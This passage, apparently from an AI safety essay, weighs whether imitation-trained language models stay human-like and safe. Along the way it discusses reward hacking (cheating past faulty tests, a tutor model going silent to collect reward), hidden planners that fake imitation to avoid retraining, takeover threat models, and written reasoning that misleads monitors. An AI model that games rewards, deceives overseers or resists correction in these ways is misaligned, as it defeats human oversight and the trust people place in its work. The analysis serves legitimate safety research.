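This allows up to 9.5% over 10 tokens and 99.995% over 1,000. Both limits account for a model drifting away from human text as it continues its own output. But they hold only for the kind of text on which the divergence is 0.01, and the divergence could be much larger in unfamiliar situations.

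A model can easily reach the second limit. Suppose it copies the writer perfectly, except that at each step it has a 0.0001 probability of doing something no human would do. This adds −ln 0.9999, or about 0.0001 nats, to its loss per step. In the experiment on small models with fading memory, changing only the random starting weights changed the loss by about 0.02 nats, 200 times as much. Yet the chance of at least one such act in 10,000 steps is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. A developer who checked 1,000 steps would have about a 90% chance of seeing none.

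### Why a better guesser may be a worse copy

A model can predict text better than people do and still have a divergence from human writers far above 0.01. Suppose the entropy of some text is 2.0 nats per token, people's loss is 3.5 and a model's is 2.8. The model predicts much better than people, but its divergence is 0.8 nats per token, 80 times the figure in the example. Nobody knows the entropy of real text, so we can't calculate a model's divergence on it this way.

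The token game is also the wrong comparison for the safety argument. It compares a model with people guessing what someone else wrote, but the safety argument depends on how the model compares with people doing their own writing. A woman who is bad at the token game still writes like herself. A model could predict her next word much better than her friends can and still occasionally write something she never would.

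Even a model that matched internet text perfectly would be matching the wrong target, because the internet includes swindlers as well as trustworthy people. A developer has to use a prompt or further training to get the model to imitate the trustworthy ones, and the loss on ordinary web text doesn't measure how well that worked.

Christiano pointed out another difficulty, which arises when a system's abilities differ from the demonstrator's. In his example, a person stacking blocks succeeds in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds. If we score the robot by how likely it is to do the same thing as the person, a slow success scores nothing, because the person never takes that long. Knocking the pile over matches the person 5% of the time, so the robot scores best by knocking it over every time.

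The KL divergence from the robot's behaviour to the person's leads to the same conclusion, since it is −ln 0.05, or 3.0 nats, if the robot always fails, and infinite if it ever succeeds slowly. The user wants a slow success, which the person never demonstrates. Christiano concluded that imitation can't guarantee that a system will do only what its user would do, and that we wouldn't want such a guarantee. Language models have the same mismatch with people, since they can state more facts than any writer could and make some mistakes that no writer would.

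### From a slip to a catastrophe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend the narrower claim that an advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating people very badly, which training pushes it not to do.

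The low probability of many rare slips in a row partly supports them. One inhuman act could delete a company's files, but taking over the world would require a long series of coordinated acts. If a plan needed 20 such acts in a row, each with an independent probability of 0.0001, its probability would be 10⁻⁸⁰.

However, each token a language model produces depends on the ones before it, so its acts are not independent. For example, once a model has begun a reply by agreeing to a harmful request, it tends to keep agreeing. A model might therefore rarely take the first step of a bad plan but be quite likely to continue once it has.

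Cohen and Hutter answer one version of this worry, in which an imitator comes to treat its own output as a story about an AI that takes over the world. They argue that an imitator of human authors would continue the story as an author would, and authors don't know how to take over the world, so their plans work only in fiction. This is a good reply for a system that writes at human level, but it is weaker for one that outperforms the people it learned from, as the chess models did at low temperature, or that has been trained further to succeed at tasks.

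Another approach is to build an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed one that keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these models gives. Here is an invented example with two models of an office worker:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Imitator |
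|---|---|---|---|
| Send the file | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Wait | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Delete the file | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The imitator's probabilities sum to 0.8. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks the worker what to do, and it never deletes the file on its own. An ordinary predictor that gave both models equal weight would average them and delete the file 10% of the time.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it stays unlikely with this imitator in charge. They also proved that the imitator asks for help less and less often. In a simulated travel agency, it asked for help about 490 times in 32,768 steps and never lost a client in 20 runs. But the proof assumes that one of the imitator's models describes the demonstrator exactly, which is unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person. The designers also had to choose,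 with little guidance, how many models the imitator takes into account. Nobody has found a practical way to apply this method to a large language model.

### The actress and her role

Yudkowsky's actress can act out a man's mistakes without being prone to them, which challenges the argument from inner workings. She could also play a kind man without being kind. The audience would see the same performance whether or not she was kind, but what she does after the play depends on her own character.

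If a model predicts a person's mistakes better than other people can, it must, like the actress, have information that the person isn't using. But an actress also has plans and wishes of her own outside the theatre, and a low loss is no evidence that a model has anything like them.

In a related argument, Yudkowsky says that a system needs some ability to plan in order to imitate people who make plans. Such planning, he argues, might reveal that the best way to achieve almost any goal is to gain control over people. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a description of what those actions do. In their view, when a model imitates a character, the routine receives the character's goal and circumstances, and the model uses the resulting plan only to predict what the character does next. Similarly, an actress can work out how her character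 would poison a rival without taking any steps to poison anyone herself.

A more worrying possibility is a hidden planner that imitates people during training to avoid being changed, then pursues its own goal later. Cohen and Hutter think training would tend to remove it. During training, the planner would help only by letting the imitation through unchanged, and a fixed "yes" would do that equally well. Training would therefore gradually repurpose the planner's weights to improve prediction. They also doubt that the planner would form the necessary beliefs, since its task doesn't require knowing that a world exists beyond the current prediction. They admit that the argument about weights is not conclusive and depends on the network's design.

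### Is the character in charge?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops the comparison with actors and authors into a theory of AI assistants. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and fictional AIs. Later training selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it. Users mostly interact with this character, and its traits largely explain the system's behavior. If the theory is right, developers can use imitation for safety by choosing a trustworthy character for the model to simulate and making that character stable.

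Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from models trained to insert security flaws into code without being asked. These models also began to express a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when models were trained on the same code with prompts that explicitly asked for it to be insecure. The theory's explanation is that secretly sabotaging someone's program suggests the Assistant is malicious, while writing insecure code on request suggests it is obedient.

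Evidence from inside the models also suggests that assistants reuse concepts the models learned from human text. Base models already contain the activation direction that separates the Assistant from other characters, and in them it seems to represent helpful, professional people. A feature that strongly controls the broad misbehaviour in GPT-4o is also active when the model reads quotes from morally dubious characters.

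A model's character can also change easily. A narrow set of bad examples was enough to alter the Assistant's general behaviour, and some emotional conversations moved models away from the Assistant's usual activations. So although a persona can be stable in ordinary use, developers can't assume that it will be.

It is also unclear whether the character controls everything the system does. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin and would ask for help with a harmless probability problem if it landed heads, or for a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. When the model completed the user's sentence about how the coin landed, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, the base model gave each result a probability of around 50%. The Assistant's preferences had affected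 the user's text. This could mean that the model itself has preferences, or that the Assistant's traits affect how it writes other characters.

In an invented example from the same work, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers then train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to make Alice lie or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the system as a whole is deceptive even though neither character lies, so checking whether Alice and Bob are honest would not reveal the problem.

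Human-like workings would not be enough to make an AI safe. Yudkowsky and Soares consider AI failures such as blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic outbursts to be signs of alien drives. *unfalsifiable stories of doom* responds that all of these are recognisably human. That seems right, but it is only partly reassuring, because people do terrible things and a powerful AI system could do them on a much larger scale. The essay also argues that such behaviour is rare and that superintelligent AIs would be acceptable if they were morally similar to people. One commenter disagreed, saying that even a single superintelligent human would be dangerous because that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's.

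### What reinforcement learning selects

After pretraining, developers train current assistants with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely, so these assistants do not purely imitate people. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, argues that this weakens the main reason for trusting language models. In pretraining, he says, a model learns to do what it observes, so if people write a certain word in some context, the model learns to write that word there. A person who sees a man queueing for ice cream, by contrast, learns that queueing leads to ice cream but joins the queue only if they want some. Kind behaviour in human text is usually sincere, so a model that copies it will mostly go on being kind when circumstances change.

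Byrnes thinks nearly all of a model's ability still comes from this copying. In his made-up example, a model's chance of writing a correct proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining here supplies 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in improvement. But the later training determines which of the behaviours learned from people the model uses.

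Developers often include a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. If π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of response y, R(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(R(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to sum to one. Suppose a model solves a programming task honestly 1% of the time, cheats its way past the automatic test 0.01% of the time and otherwise fails. Passing the test earns a reward of 1, failing earns 0, and β is 0.1. The table shows the result for two tests, both of which accept every cheat. The sound test also accepts every honest solution, while the faulty one has a 50% chance of rejecting each honest solution, which therefore earns 0.5 on average.

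| Response | Before training | Sound test | Faulty test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 1% | 98.6% | 31.7% |
| Cheating | 0.01% | 1.0% | 47.1% |
| Failure | 98.99% | 0.4% | 21.2% |

With the sound test, honest solutions remain 100 times as common as cheating, as they were in the imitator. But cheating becomes about 100 times as common as before, because the model now rarely fails. With the faulty test, cheating becomes the most common response, even though the imitator almost never cheated.

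Byrnes describes much the same two effects in words. In his account, training on human feedback removes incoherent and grumpy behaviour, but it can't separate sincere kindness from kindness that will end when an opportunity arises, so the ratio between them stays the same. Rewarding success however it is achieved then shifts the ratio towards the insincere kind. He supports this last step with theoretical arguments and with reports from heavy users that newer models lie and cheat more. He accepts that better tests would reduce the effect but doubts they can eliminate it.

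### Does the penalty keep the model human-like?

The penalty for diverging from the starting model is weaker protection than it may seem. Raising an act's probability from 0.0001 to 1 can add a one-time divergence of ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, which is small per token in a long conversation.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, demonstrated this with Mixtral, an open base model. They trained it to play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Each conversation had 256 tokens, and they limited the teacher's total divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also went silent, which the scoring program rated as neutral, giving the teacher a steady reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the start, when the teacher switched to silence. After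 that, the base model gave continued silence a high probability, so staying silent added almost no divergence.

With a limit of only 10 nats, the teacher was silent less reliably, but a language model judge still preferred the base model's teaching 85% of the time. This limit roughly means the new behaviour can be at most about 22,000 times as likely as in the base model. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. They think the base model gave this behaviour a higher probability than people would, and that reinforcement learning exploited the error.

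Their theory suggests why such errors are hard to avoid. In a situation with no precedent, a careful imitator must give some probability to the demonstrator starting to do something simple and strange, because no record contradicts it. Reinforcement learning can amplify that probability, however trustworthy the demonstrator is. The proof concerns an idealised predictor that nobody could build, so the teaching experiment is better evidence about language models. It used only one base model and one crude reward, but it shows that the problem can occur.

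### Two views of where this leads

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes extends the argument to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people. He sees only two practical ways for an AI to do impressive things: imitating people, or searching for whatever actions achieve a goal. If language models keep relying mainly on imitation, he expects that they will never reach superintelligence and that some other kind of AI will. The other possibility he sees is that developers make language models rely on goal-seeking. In both cases, he expects the resulting system to be ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it. Unlike Yudkowsky, he does not think the difference between predicting and imitating makes pure imitators dangerous.

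A commenter objected that people also seek goals and invent, but their social instincts usually keep them from being ruthless. The commenter suggested that an imitator might learn this whole pattern and go beyond its training data in the same way. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, but not the general process by which Joe learns. He offers little direct evidence for this limit. His argument about goal-seeking is more relevant to current systems, because developers already use a great deal of reinforcement learning.

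*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues for optimism on the grounds that training usually produces what it aims at. It compares a model to a child who grows up in a culture that considers lending at interest immoral and very likely comes to agree. The essay doesn't discuss what happens when reinforcement learning follows imitation. In the example with the faulty test, the problem is that the model learns exactly what training rewards. The essay says developers can find and fix such problems in successive versions, as engineers did with cars and aeroplanes. This works best for failures that are common enough to notice and mild enough to survive.

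Marks and colleagues expect a large increase in reinforcement learning to create more opportunities for goals that belong to no character. But their impression is that the persona theory predicted assistants' behaviour no worse in 2025 than before, even though developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning that year.

### Which arguments need human-like internals

The arithmetic of rare acts, the effect of rewards, and the guarantee for an imitator that asks for help depend only on a model's probabilities, so they apply whether or not the model thinks like a person. Cohen and Hutter's main argument against extinction doesn't require the model to think like a person either, but it does require the imitation to stay good in situations where no person has ever acted.

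Human-like internals matter most for predicting what a model will do in situations that nobody can test, such as when it has the power to resist correction. If its kindness comes from something like a kind person's motives, there is some reason to expect that kindness to last. Marks and colleagues also expect dangerous traits in such a model to look familiar, like ambition or resentment, so auditors could search for them using features learned from human text. They caution that familiar features may just be the easiest to find. The circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku support this caution. When the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, it gets to Austin partly by first identifying Texas, as a person might, but it adds numbers in a way that people don't.

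*Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI* recommends reading a system's written reasoning. For this to work, the writing must reflect the real reasons for what the system does, though the model doesn't have to think like a person between one word and the next. Haiku wrote that it had carried the one when it hadn't, so a monitor who reads only the text could approve of reasoning that never took place.
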